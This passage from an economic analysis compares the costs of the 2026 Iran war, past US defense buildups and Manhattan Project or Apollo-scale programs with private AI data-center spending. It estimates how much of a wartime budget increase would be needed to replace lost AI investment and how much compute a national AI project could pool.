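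CSIS estimated the war's total cost up to the ceasefire period at $34–42 billion, counting only spending that the peacetime budget did not already cover. Munitions made up $26.1 billion of this. Extra flying, sailing and combat pay came to only $0.75 billion, because the Pentagon would have paid the same crews and run the same ships anyway. The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, had a similar estimate of more than $42 billion by September, including $15 billion for missile interceptors, according to *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks* (Gould, 2026).

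The daily cost fell quickly. It averaged almost $1.9 billion in the first six days, when American forces relied on long-range missiles. Once they had suppressed Iran's air defenses, aircraft could fly close enough to drop guided bombs. A Tomahawk missile costs $2.6 million, while a guided bomb that delivers the same 1,000-pound payload costs about $100,000. Between late July and late October, the Pentagon's estimate rose by about $100 million a day. One public cost tracker projected $1 billion a day from the first week and reached $113 billion, well over twice the official figure.

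A war against China might never reach that cheaper phase, because China's air defenses would be much harder to suppress. Daily costs from the later months of the Iran war are therefore a poor guide to those of a larger war.

### The supplemental request

On June 24, nearly four months after the war began, the White House asked for a supplemental appropriation of $87.6 billion, including about $67 billion for the military (Zengerle, 2026, *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*). Hegseth testified to the Senate in July that just over $17 billion would cover operations, training, lost equipment and similar expenses. About $46 billion would go to what the Pentagon calls "accelerating critical capabilities," including $21 billion for munitions and new production lines and almost $12 billion for drones, satellites, advanced computing and other projects.

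The second category pays to replace missiles the armed forces fired in this war. It also pays for a longer buildup, much as Truman's requests did in 1950. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Pentagon officials said the supplemental could include weapons already in the regular budget request for fiscal 2027, so adding the two together may count some purchases twice.

More than five months later, Congress had not passed the request. Democrats opposed the unpopular war and asked why the Pentagon needed more when it had not yet committed all the money from 2025. Republicans then tried to move most of the request into the reconciliation bill, which stalled. The September stopgap also left out the war money.

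Congress has moved much faster in other wars. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked for about $75 billion within days of invading Iraq, and signed the resulting law about three weeks later. In 1950 Truman made his first large request about four weeks after North Korea's invasion, and the House Appropriations Committee soon approved it. The delay in 2026 reflects opposition to this war more than a limit on how fast Congress can act. If China attacked American forces, the politics would probably look more like 1950.

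The Pentagon has had to pay for the war out of its existing budget. CSIS warned before the June request that the department would run short of operating funds later in the summer. Officials could not use the 2025 reconciliation money instead, because that law did not let them transfer it to other purposes. Gould reports that senior commanders think the long deployments in the Middle East are eroding readiness elsewhere.

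For nine months, the Iran war has used up money the Pentagon could otherwise have spent on other things, possibly including computing. It has not brought the kind of budget increase that could replace private AI investment. A government that wanted to support AI companies in the first months of a war might have no new money to do so.

### Private AI investment during the war

The four companies' combined capital spending plans for 2026 rose from just over $640 billion before the war to $720–740 billion in late October. Their actual spending grew from about $130 billion in the first quarter to roughly $175 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third. At the third-quarter pace, the companies spend as much in three weeks as the Pentagon says the war has cost since February.

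The war hurt the economy. CSIS found that jet fuel cost $4.46 a gallon, 22 percent more than the Pentagon had budgeted, and thought an estimate of $40 billion in extra fuel costs for the American public looked accurate. Moody's estimated the total cost to Americans at $132 billion, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. But data centers run on electricity, and oil generates less than 1 percent of US electricity. Higher fuel prices raise construction and delivery costs and leave Amazon's customers with less to spend. Neither effect was large enough to make the companies cut their spending plans.

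Investors also had reason to doubt that money from the Gulf would keep coming. State funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought stakes in AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gulf governments under missile attack might want to keep that money at home. The four largest companies had little need for it because they fund most of their capital spending from operating cash. Alphabet could also still raise money in capital markets, as it did with large bond and share sales in the third quarter. Developers that depend on outside investors were more exposed. They rent much of what the four companies build, so a serious shortage of Gulf money could eventually have reduced demand for data centers.

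The war could have affected AI capital spending even though companies raised their plans. They might have raised them further in peacetime, and part of the increase covered higher prices for memory and storage rather than more capacity. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion but attributed the cut to late deliveries of data-center capacity. Any effect of the war was probably much smaller than the growth in demand for AI.

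### Why a war over Taiwan would be different

Iran makes nothing that data centers need in large quantities. The most important AI chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which kept running in 2026. The Gulf war threatened those plants only indirectly, through Taiwan's energy supply. Taiwan was buying roughly a third of its imported natural gas from Qatar, whose tankers have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so a long closure of the strait could have left the island short of electricity. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off its fuel imports and chip exports at the same time.

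China is also one of the largest US trading partners, while US trade with Iran was negligible even before the war. Losing Chinese goods would disrupt supplies of electrical equipment and many electronics besides chips, and would hurt the technology companies' retail and advertising sales.

The scale of the fighting also matters. In 2026 the armed forces did not need to compete significantly with technology companies for construction workers, generators or borrowed money. Even the unfunded supplemental amounts to only 0.2 percent of GDP, and an increase like the one during the Korean War would be more than 40 times as large.

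The Iran war shows that AI investment can grow despite high oil prices, falling confidence among one group of investors and a modest military campaign. This helps in judging the effects of small wars elsewhere, and perhaps of the first weeks of a Taiwan crisis, if ships are still sailing. The war can't be used to estimate how much investment would remain once chip deliveries stopped.

### Iraq and Afghanistan: the low benchmark

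The wars after September 11, 2001, raised defense spending more slowly than the Korean War did, but for much longer. National defense outlays rose from $305 billion in fiscal 2001, or 2.9 percent of GDP, to $694 billion in fiscal 2010, or about 4.7 percent, according to the White House budget office's historical tables. The increase of 1.8 percentage points was a fifth of the increase during the Korean War.

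In the 2026 economy, an increase of 1.8 points would be about $585 billion a year, almost exactly the central estimate of what the four companies are spending on AI that year. But the increase took nine years. By fiscal 2003, the year of the Iraq invasion, spending had risen by only 0.7 points, equivalent to about $230 billion in the 2026 economy. Private AI investment could collapse within months in a future war, while the defense budget would take most of a decade to grow by a similar amount if it followed the same path.

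Some of the 1.8-point increase came from the recession rather than the wars. Defense was 4.2 percent of GDP in fiscal 2008, and its share then rose partly because output fell. Growth in the Pentagon's regular budget also contributed, as it did during the Korean War.

The post-2001 wars are a better lower benchmark for wartime defense spending than the Iran war because they lasted long enough for Congress to change the budget. About two million Americans served in them over 20 years, while the Iran war involved about 70,000 in its first four months, including people outside the region. But spending in a war with China could fall below even the post-2001 benchmark if the war were short, or if it consisted mainly of a blockade that the United States answered with sanctions. Private AI investment might then drop sharply while defense spending hardly increased.

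### Where new defense money goes

Most of the large increase in the fiscal 2027 request would go to procurement and research as the Pentagon prepares for a major war. CSIS breaks down the part of the increase that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation.

| Purpose | Reconciliation request ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Defense industry, including over $48 billion for critical minerals | 113 |
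| Next-generation technology and autonomy | 103 |
| Munitions | 47 |
| Housing and other facilities | 36 |
| Golden Dome | 17 |
| Other | about 34 |

The Iran war has made munitions the most urgent item, and they appear in almost every funding proposal now before Congress. The reconciliation request includes $47 billion for them, and the supplemental includes $21 billion. Even so, *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Center for a New American Security, calls the 2027 budget necessary but insufficient. Factories need time as well as money to make more missiles, which is one reason Hegseth argues that companies will not expand without a large budget.

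Golden Dome, the missile defense program, would get $17.9 billion, of which all but $0.8 billion depends on reconciliation. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has warned that development would stop without money in fiscal 2027. The munitions accounts pay for the interceptors that shot down Iranian missiles, so total missile defense spending is larger than Golden Dome's budget.

Hegseth names shipbuilding among the main reasons for the $1.5 trillion request, and the House bill includes money for a new class of battleship, which committee Democrats call useless. Little of the shipbuilding money would come directly through reconciliation. The Navy's entire share of the $350 billion in reconciliation money is about 11 percent, or $38 billion, though some of the money for the defense industry could also help shipyards.

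Congress funds military pay through the regular appropriations bill because the armed forces have to meet payroll whether or not a reconciliation bill passes. The Senate draft includes $56.1 billion for active-duty soldiers, $42.9 billion for Navy personnel and $17.6 billion for Marine Corps personnel.

Congress is least likely to grant the money that officials could most easily move to AI infrastructure. About 70 percent of the reconciliation request would go to accounts that the Office of the Secretary of Defense manages, with little public detail about what that money would buy. CSIS notes that this gives the office considerable flexibility and makes congressional oversight harder. Ordinary appropriations, by contrast, tie most money to particular programs.

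The administration also took a risk by relying on the reconciliation bill to fund its newest priorities. Breaking Defense (2026) lists Golden Dome, munitions and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for drones and other autonomous weapons, among the programs that depend on it. If the bill fails, they will have to compete with ships, aircraft and military pay for money in the regular budget. A future AI program that relied on a special bill for funding could face the same risk.

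### How much of the budget is for AI

Published estimates of the Pentagon's spending on AI range from under $2 billion to more than $100 billion, mostly because they count different things.

The narrowest figures cover projects whose main purpose is to develop or adopt AI. The Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for these projects in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it presented a separate total of $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Counting a drone's full cost as AI spending includes its engine and airframe, but a software-only figure may leave out sensors and processors that the software needs to work.

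The broadest figure is the $103 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy in the 2027 reconciliation request. That category includes AI, cheap drones, and counter-drone weapons, and public documents do not show how much would go to computing. Congress has not approved the request and now probably won't.

| Measure | Amount ($ billions) | Share of the four companies' estimated AI spending in 2026 |
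|---|---|---|
| AI projects, fiscal 2025 request | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| Autonomy and autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 request | 13.4 | 2% |
| Next-generation technology and autonomy, fiscal 2027 reconciliation request | 103 | 18% |

The shares use the central estimate of $580 billion for private AI spending. The narrower figures are much more useful for a comparison with data centers and chips, but even they include research staff and software. Classified programs and AI inside larger weapons programs could each add a good deal to the total. The Pentagon does not, for example, report a missile's guidance software separately from the missile.

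Adding the Pentagon's cloud and AI contracts to private capital spending would count some of the same computing power twice. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total through 2028, and in 2025 it signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts pay for services that run mostly on servers owned by the cloud companies, and private capital spending already includes those servers.

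The Pentagon therefore has little AI infrastructure spending of its own to expand. To replace a large part of private AI investment, it would need a program many times larger than any it runs now, and it would have to rely on the same companies to build and operate the data centers.

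## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and a national AI project

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are a better guide than a whole defense budget to what the United States might spend on a single technology. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, and NASA cost about 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo. The four technology companies' capital spending in 2026 equals 2.2 percent of GDP. A national AI project the size of either program would be smaller than the private build-out, and most of its advantage would come from gathering chips in one place.

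### What the two programs cost

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was $148 million through 1944. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. The spending was easy to hide in a war budget because it peaked at only 1 percent of federal spending.

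Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion, of which 63 percent went to the uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 21 percent to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, and 4 percent to the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that 73 percent of the total paid for plant and 27 percent for operations, and describes the project as more industrial production than scientific research. AI companies also spend far more on equipment and buildings than on any single experiment.

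Apollo lasted from fiscal 1960 to fiscal 1973, and its spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Congressional Research Service gives a total of $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, because it includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Spending the same share of GDP as Apollo did would have taken $702 billion in 2019, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. In the larger economy of 2026, it would take about $1.1 trillion, roughly what the four companies spend in a year and a half.

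Published shares of GDP differ because some cover Apollo and others cover all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4 percent for Apollo alone, which cost $3.0 billion in 1966, or 2.2 percent of federal outlays. CBS News reports that NASA as a whole took about 4.4 percent of the federal budget that year, twice as much, and that corresponds to 0.8 percent of GDP. (The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's funding at only $4.5 billion, or 0.6 percent, which probably leaves out part of the agency's budget.)

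The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year for Manhattan Project spending, while Brookings gives 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, an annual rate of nearly 0.6 percent of GDP. The project's entire five-year cost was about 0.9 percent of one year's GDP, so a figure that high probably covers all five years.

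| Program | Share of GDP | Equivalent in 2026 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | 130 |
| Apollo alone, 1966 | 0.4% | 130 |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.8% | 260 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | 2.2% | 730 |

### What an AI project of that size could train

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a program could achieve, without predicting or recommending one. It assumes that the government would start the project, pool private computing power and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo-era NASA. At mid-2025 GDP, that meant $122 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's share and $244 billion at NASA's.

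They converted the larger budget into computing power, or compute, as follows. The project would spend $244 billion in each of three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar spent on the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, bought 22 billion operations a second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chips would improve by 30 percent a year, so a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much in the second year and 1.69 times as much in the third. The project would then use all its chips for one training run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They would average 40 percent of their top speed, and using less precise 8-bit arithmetic would double the number of operations. Multiplying all this together gives

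0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

That budget would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. A Manhattan-sized budget would buy half as many and support a training run half as large.

Berg and Ho also projected that Nvidia's sales to American customers would reach 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which they estimated would be enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations. At the speed and utilization used in their other calculation, 27 million chips would perform a little under 2 × 10²⁹. In their conclusion they use about 2 × 10²⁹, which was 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4.

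Berg and Ho calculate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 gigawatts for New York City. Large power plants have usually taken about five years to build. But energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to get equipment first. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost only about $8 billion, and they conclude that chips would run short before electricity did.

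Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need 29 gigawatts. Even if chips became 40 percent more efficient in each of the following two years, as Berg and Ho assume, the total would be 15 gigawatts. They seem to have reduced power use in proportion to the chips' 40 percent utilization, but a chip running below its top speed still draws much of its full power. Fifteen gigawatts is about 3 percent of US electricity generation, while the Manhattan Project used around 0.9 percent, according to a figure Wellerstein cites. Electricity could therefore delay a national AI project more than Berg and Ho expected, unless the project split the training run among several sites.

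### New money and pooled chips

Earlier work at Epoch AI examined whether compute for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year through the end of the decade. At that rate, runs would reach about the size of the national project's by 2030. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would get there about two years sooner, by the end of 2027.

Very little of this gain depends on new money, because American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, close to the whole Apollo-sized budget. Berg and Ho's result therefore assumes roughly the number of chips the country would have had anyway. Pooling those chips would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, which is about one year's growth if compute grows fourfold annually. The rest of the gain must come mainly from using an unusually large share of the pool for a single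 run and finding the power for it.

If government money instead added to private spending and doubled the number of chips, the gain would equal only about six months of growth at the same rate. Even that estimate assumes manufacturers could double their output without raising prices, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out the effect of extra demand on prices.

They also warn that a war over Taiwan might prompt such a project. Nvidia would then be less likely to deliver all the hardware, although the war could make the government more determined to push ahead. This caveat weakens the case for new money much more than the case for pooling, because a government could still take control of chips already running in American data centers after new deliveries stopped. That would be a one-time gain, however, and any further growth would need new chips.

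### The same comparison in late 2026

Private spending has grown so much since July 2025 that an Apollo-sized program would no longer match it. At 0.8 percent of 2026 GDP, the program would cost $260 billion a year, 36 percent of what the four companies plan to spend. A Manhattan-sized program would cost 18 percent of that planned spending. Berg and Ho's larger project would have spent $732 billion over three years, about what the companies expect to spend in 2026 alone.

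An extra $260 billion would equal 45 percent of the four companies' AI spending, using the central estimate of $580 billion. If it bought 45 percent more chips and the companies did not cut their own spending in response, it would be worth about three months of growth.

The money would matter more if it all went to one project. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A single government buyer with $260 billion a year could soon have far more compute than any lab, although the gap is smaller than these figures suggest because much of the labs' spending is rent, while the government would buy chips outright. But demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, so the government could spend that much quickly only by taking chips that companies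 had ordered, which would make a legal right to priority delivery as important as the money.

### Where the largest training runs stand

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A more recent New York Times estimate, reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷. Berg and Ho's run, at 2 × 10²⁹, would be 200 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate companies would reach that size around 2030 without a national project.

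They probably already have enough chips to go much faster. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, about 150,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. The world total therefore probably passed Berg and Ho's figure of 27 million during 2026, although their figure was for the United States only.

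Developers have chosen to spread this capacity over many uses. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development compute on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's total compute went to serving customers. A government could order one enormous run, but companies competing to build the best model have not tried anything close to it, which suggests they see better uses for the chips. A two-year gain in the size of the largest run might therefore bring a much smaller gain in what AI can do.

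### How much pooling would gain now

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show how much compute the government could gather from the leading labs.

| Lab | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
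| Total | 6.13 | – |

Together the five labs had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, merging the labs would provide the same gain as 9 to 11 months of growth, close to Berg and Ho's estimate.

The government could go further by taking chips that the labs do not use. The five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent, including chips they rented to labs. If that share applied to the chips in operation, they had about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 6.5 times OpenAI's compute, and taking all of it would be worth 14 to 16 months. Seizing these chips would also shut down the AI services that other businesses rent from these companies and the systems that choose ads for Google and Meta, whose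 revenue pays for new data centers. Some of the chips are also abroad.

Even the smaller merger would be hard to carry out. Chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia need different software and sit in separate buildings, so engineers could not simply combine them for one training run. Berg and Ho add that a very large run needs a series of smaller trials first, and that having more chips does not remove this need. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and much more work than the company expected, perhaps partly for this reason. Keeping ChatGPT and similar products running would also use many of the pooled chips.

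The potential gain may shrink if the largest labs keep expanding faster than everyone else. In Epoch AI's example, two labs that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would have about 80 percent within five years. A government that took over the larger lab would then have much less compute to add from elsewhere.

### The argument that trillion-dollar spending is feasible

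Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were surprisingly cheap compared with the AI spending to come. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that worldwide AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP. He expected companies to keep investing as long as each new generation of models earned enough revenue to justify the next. He also argued that natural gas could supply the electricity and that chipmakers could build the factories.

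Aschenbrenner used earlier investment booms to show that an economy can support spending on this scale. Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40 percent of a year's GDP, equivalent to $11 trillion in the United States in 2024. American telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. Governments have raised even more in wartime. Britain and Japan each borrowed more than their entire GDP during World War II, and the United States borrowed over 60 percent of its GDP, equivalent to more than $17 trillion.

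The railway and telecom booms are the better precedents for private AI spending, because companies can't raise money the way a government at war can. Wartime borrowing does show that a government could afford a trillion-dollar AI program if it were determined to have one. The program would equal three percent of GDP, while defense spending rose by 35 percentage points of GDP in World War II. But most of the wartime borrowing paid for the fighting, and a future government would start with far more debt.

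Private spending has so far grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected. He forecast about $500 billion worldwide for 2026. Goldman Sachs puts the actual figure at around $1 trillion, with just under $600 billion of it in the United States. Investment has therefore reached the level he forecast for 2027 a year early, though the American part is only about 1.8 percent of US GDP. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a narrower measure and finds that AI-related investment reached about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter, the same share as NASA at its peak.

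The forecasts for later years are much more doubtful. Aschenbrenner expected about $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Analysts instead expect the hyperscalers' capital spending to level off at 3 percent of GDP from 2027 through 2029, according to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force*. That would be more than twice the telecom boom's peak of 1.2 percent but less than half the housing boom's 6.6 percent. Goddard's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026) reports a projection, published by Brookings, that AI infrastructure investment will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year, compared with an average of about 4 percent for the British railways. Epoch AI thinks that capital spending would have to more than double every year for the leading labs to keep growing fourfold annually much beyond 2027, and that this would be feasible only if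 AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth.

### Whether the government would take over

Aschenbrenner also thought that national security could lead the government to combine the country's AI resources in one project, and expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. A critic on an online forum accepted the investment forecasts and the military importance of AI but not this conclusion. The critic pointed out that tanks, missiles and the factories that make them depend on electricity, yet the United States never had a Manhattan Project for electricity. The armed forces also buy steel, computers and explosives from private industry, and protect their secrets in the last few steps of making a weapon. If AI is a general input like these, the military can buy it and keep only its own applications secret.

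Others in the same discussion replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck, because training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, much as building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium. A rival that stole the finished model would not need a cluster to train its own. One commenter thought governments might still act too late, after the necessary chips and knowledge had spread too widely to control.

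So far events fit the critic's view better, since private companies have built and paid for nearly all of the new capacity. But they did so while they could still buy chips and raise money. If a war prevented that, the government could pay for data centers and let companies run them, as it did with aluminum and rubber plants in World War II, without setting up a secret laboratory.

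## A US–China war: possible budgets set against AI investment

A defense buildup as large as the Korean War's would cost about $3 trillion a year in today's economy. A quarter of that would be enough to replace all the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. But a buildup like the one after September 11, 2001, would cost only about $600 billion a year, less than the four companies' capital spending. No American buildup since 1953 has been much larger than the one after 2001.

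### Converting past surges to today's economy

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts $1.0727 trillion at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of $33.3 trillion. The fiscal 2027 debt projections in the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) imply the same figure. One percent of GDP is therefore $333 billion, slightly more than in 2026.

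The table multiplies that figure by the rise in defense outlays as a share of GDP, using historical tables from the White House (2020). The 2027 request is already in dollars and is budget authority, not outlays.

| Increase | Defense, % of GDP | Rise in points | Years taken | Equivalent today ($ billions a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 request | 3.2 to 4.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 446 |
| After 2001 | 2.9 to 4.7 | 1.8 | 9 | 600 |
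| Korean War | 4.9 to 13.8 | 8.9 | 3 | 2,960 |
| World War II | 1.7 to 37.0 | 35.3 | 4 | 11,760 |

Two other buildups fall at the low end of the range. Defense spending rose by 2.0 percentage points of GDP between fiscal 1965 and fiscal 1968, during the Vietnam War, and by 1.5 points between 1979 and 1986, when the United States was at peace. Increases of the same share of GDP today would be about $670 billion and $500 billion. The post-2001 figure is therefore a fair stand-in for US buildups of the past 70 years, but not for the larger one during the Korean War.

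The four companies' $730 billion equals 2.2% of GDP. If the government replaced all of it, that program alone would be a bigger increase than any buildup since the Korean War.

### The break-even share

The break-even share is the part of a budget increase that would have to go to AI infrastructure to make up for lost private investment:

break-even share = lost private investment ÷ increase in the defense budget

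If a war stopped all $730 billion of the four companies' capital spending and the defense budget rose as it did during the Korean War, replacing that spending would take about 25 percent of the budget increase ($730 billion ÷ $2,960 billion). If the budget rose as it did after 2001, it would take 122 percent ($730 billion ÷ $600 billion), so the government could spend the entire increase on data centers and still not replace what the companies had been spending.

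The next table repeats the calculation for smaller losses and for capital spending of $1.1 trillion, roughly what analysts expect the largest companies to spend in 2027.

| Budget increase | 25% of $730bn lost | 50% lost | All lost | 25% of $1.1tn lost | 50% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 request | 41% | 82% | 164% | 62% | 123% | 247% |
| After 2001 | 30% | 61% | 122% | 46% | 92% | 183% |
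| Korean War | 6% | 12% | 25% | 9% | 19% | 37% |
| World War II | 2% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The lost investment as a share of the budget increase depends about as much on the size of the increase as on the size of the loss. The share is four times as large if all the investment is lost rather than a quarter of it, and five times as large if the budget rises as it did after 2001 rather than as it did during the Korean War. A year's growth in private spending, from $730 billion to $1.1 trillion, raises every share by half.

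A government that wanted to replace only the $580 billion that is probably for AI in 2026 would need 20 percent of a Korea-sized rise. Exceeding the peacetime level would take more. If companies would have invested $1.1 trillion in peacetime and the war removed half of that, spending 30 percent of a Korea-sized rise, or about $890 billion, would bring total investment to 31 percent above the peacetime level.

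All these shares assume constant prices. But between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1942, the price index for defense purchases rose 54 percent, while prices across the economy rose 12 percent, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*. Part of the rise in the defense index reflects a change in what the armed forces were buying. If a rush of orders raised the price of AI equipment and construction by half, replacing $730 billion worth would cost about $1.1 trillion, and the right-hand side of the table would apply to 2026 as well.

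### The Korean case by multiples

Measuring the Korean War buildup as a multiple of the prewar budget mostly gives a smaller rise. National defense outlays went from $13.7 billion to $52.8 billion, a multiple of 3.85. But GDP in current dollars grew by more than a third over those three years, through both inflation and real growth, so the defense budget would have risen somewhat even at a constant share of GDP. As a share of GDP, defense spending grew only 2.8-fold. The 2.8 multiple is the fairer match for the calculation above, which also holds the size of the economy constant.

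Either of two figures could serve as today's prewar budget. CBO projects $885 billion of defense outlays for fiscal 2026, which excludes spending from the 2025 reconciliation law. The full national defense budget is $1,058 billion, some of which the Pentagon will not pay out for years. The equivalent of the 1950 figure lies between the two.

| Multiple | Rise from $885 billion ($ billions) | Rise from $1,058 billion ($ billions) | Share needed to replace $730 billion |
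|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, 3.85 times | 2,520 | 3,010 | 24–29% |
| Share of GDP, 2.8 times | 1,590 | 1,900 | 38–46% |

The fairer multiple gives an increase of $1.6–1.9 trillion, or about 5 percentage points of GDP, because the United States now starts with a smaller military relative to its economy than in 1950.

The $3 trillion figure is best read as an estimate of what the country could afford at Korean War levels of sacrifice. The multiple is better suited to the more practical question of how far an existing military and its suppliers can expand in three years. Recruits need instructors, and new production lines need engineers from the old ones, so on this view a military that starts smaller will still be smaller after three years, even if taxpayers would accept more spending.

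Neither multiple gives a usable estimate when taken from World War II. Defense spending in dollars grew almost 48-fold between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1944, and 48 times today's defense budget is about $50 trillion, roughly one and a half times the size of the US economy.

### A war would shrink the economy

In February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cut US GDP by 6.6 percent in its first year, China's by 11 percent and the world's by 9.6 percent, or $10.6 trillion. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cut US GDP by 3.2 percent.

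The estimate combines shocks to chips, trade and financial markets. The chip shock removes Taiwan's output, which is 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and China's exports of older chips. The model assumes that industries using chips shrink as much as their chip supply does, which cuts production of advanced electronics outside China by 75 percent. Trade between the United States and China drops to zero, and American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. Financial uncertainty rises about as much as it did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. To avoid double counting, the model applies only the larger of the chip and trade shocks to each industry. It assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

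The American figure looks low, partly because it leaves out Chinese bans on exports of critical minerals and magnets. It also may not capture the full effect of a crash in AI stocks and a slump in AI investment, which Bloomberg Economics names as a reason the loss could be larger. If the four companies stopped all capital spending, demand worth 2.2 percent of GDP would disappear, although much of that money buys imported equipment, which does not count toward US GDP. The figure could also be too high, because the model assumes a full year of war for simplicity, while its authors think a war of a few months is plausible.

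RAND, the policy research organization, gave a similar range in 2016, estimating that a year-long war would reduce US GDP by 5–10 percent, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. *War with China*, the RAND study by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, concluded that China's economy would suffer far more. The agreement between the two US estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the objection that nobody has estimated the GDP cost well, because such a war lies far outside the history economists use to fit their models, and that RAND's attempt was not really econometric. Estimates of the total damage also vary widely. A paper described by the Taipei Times (2026) cites losses of $2–3 trillion from the research firm Rhodium and $10 trillion from Bloomberg.

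A 6.6 percent loss of GDP would hardly change the break-even share. GDP would be $31.1 trillion, and a rise in defense spending equal to the Korean War's as a share of GDP would be $2.77 trillion. Replacing $730 billion of AI investment would take 26 percent of that rise instead of 25 percent. With a 10 percent loss of GDP, it would take 27 percent.

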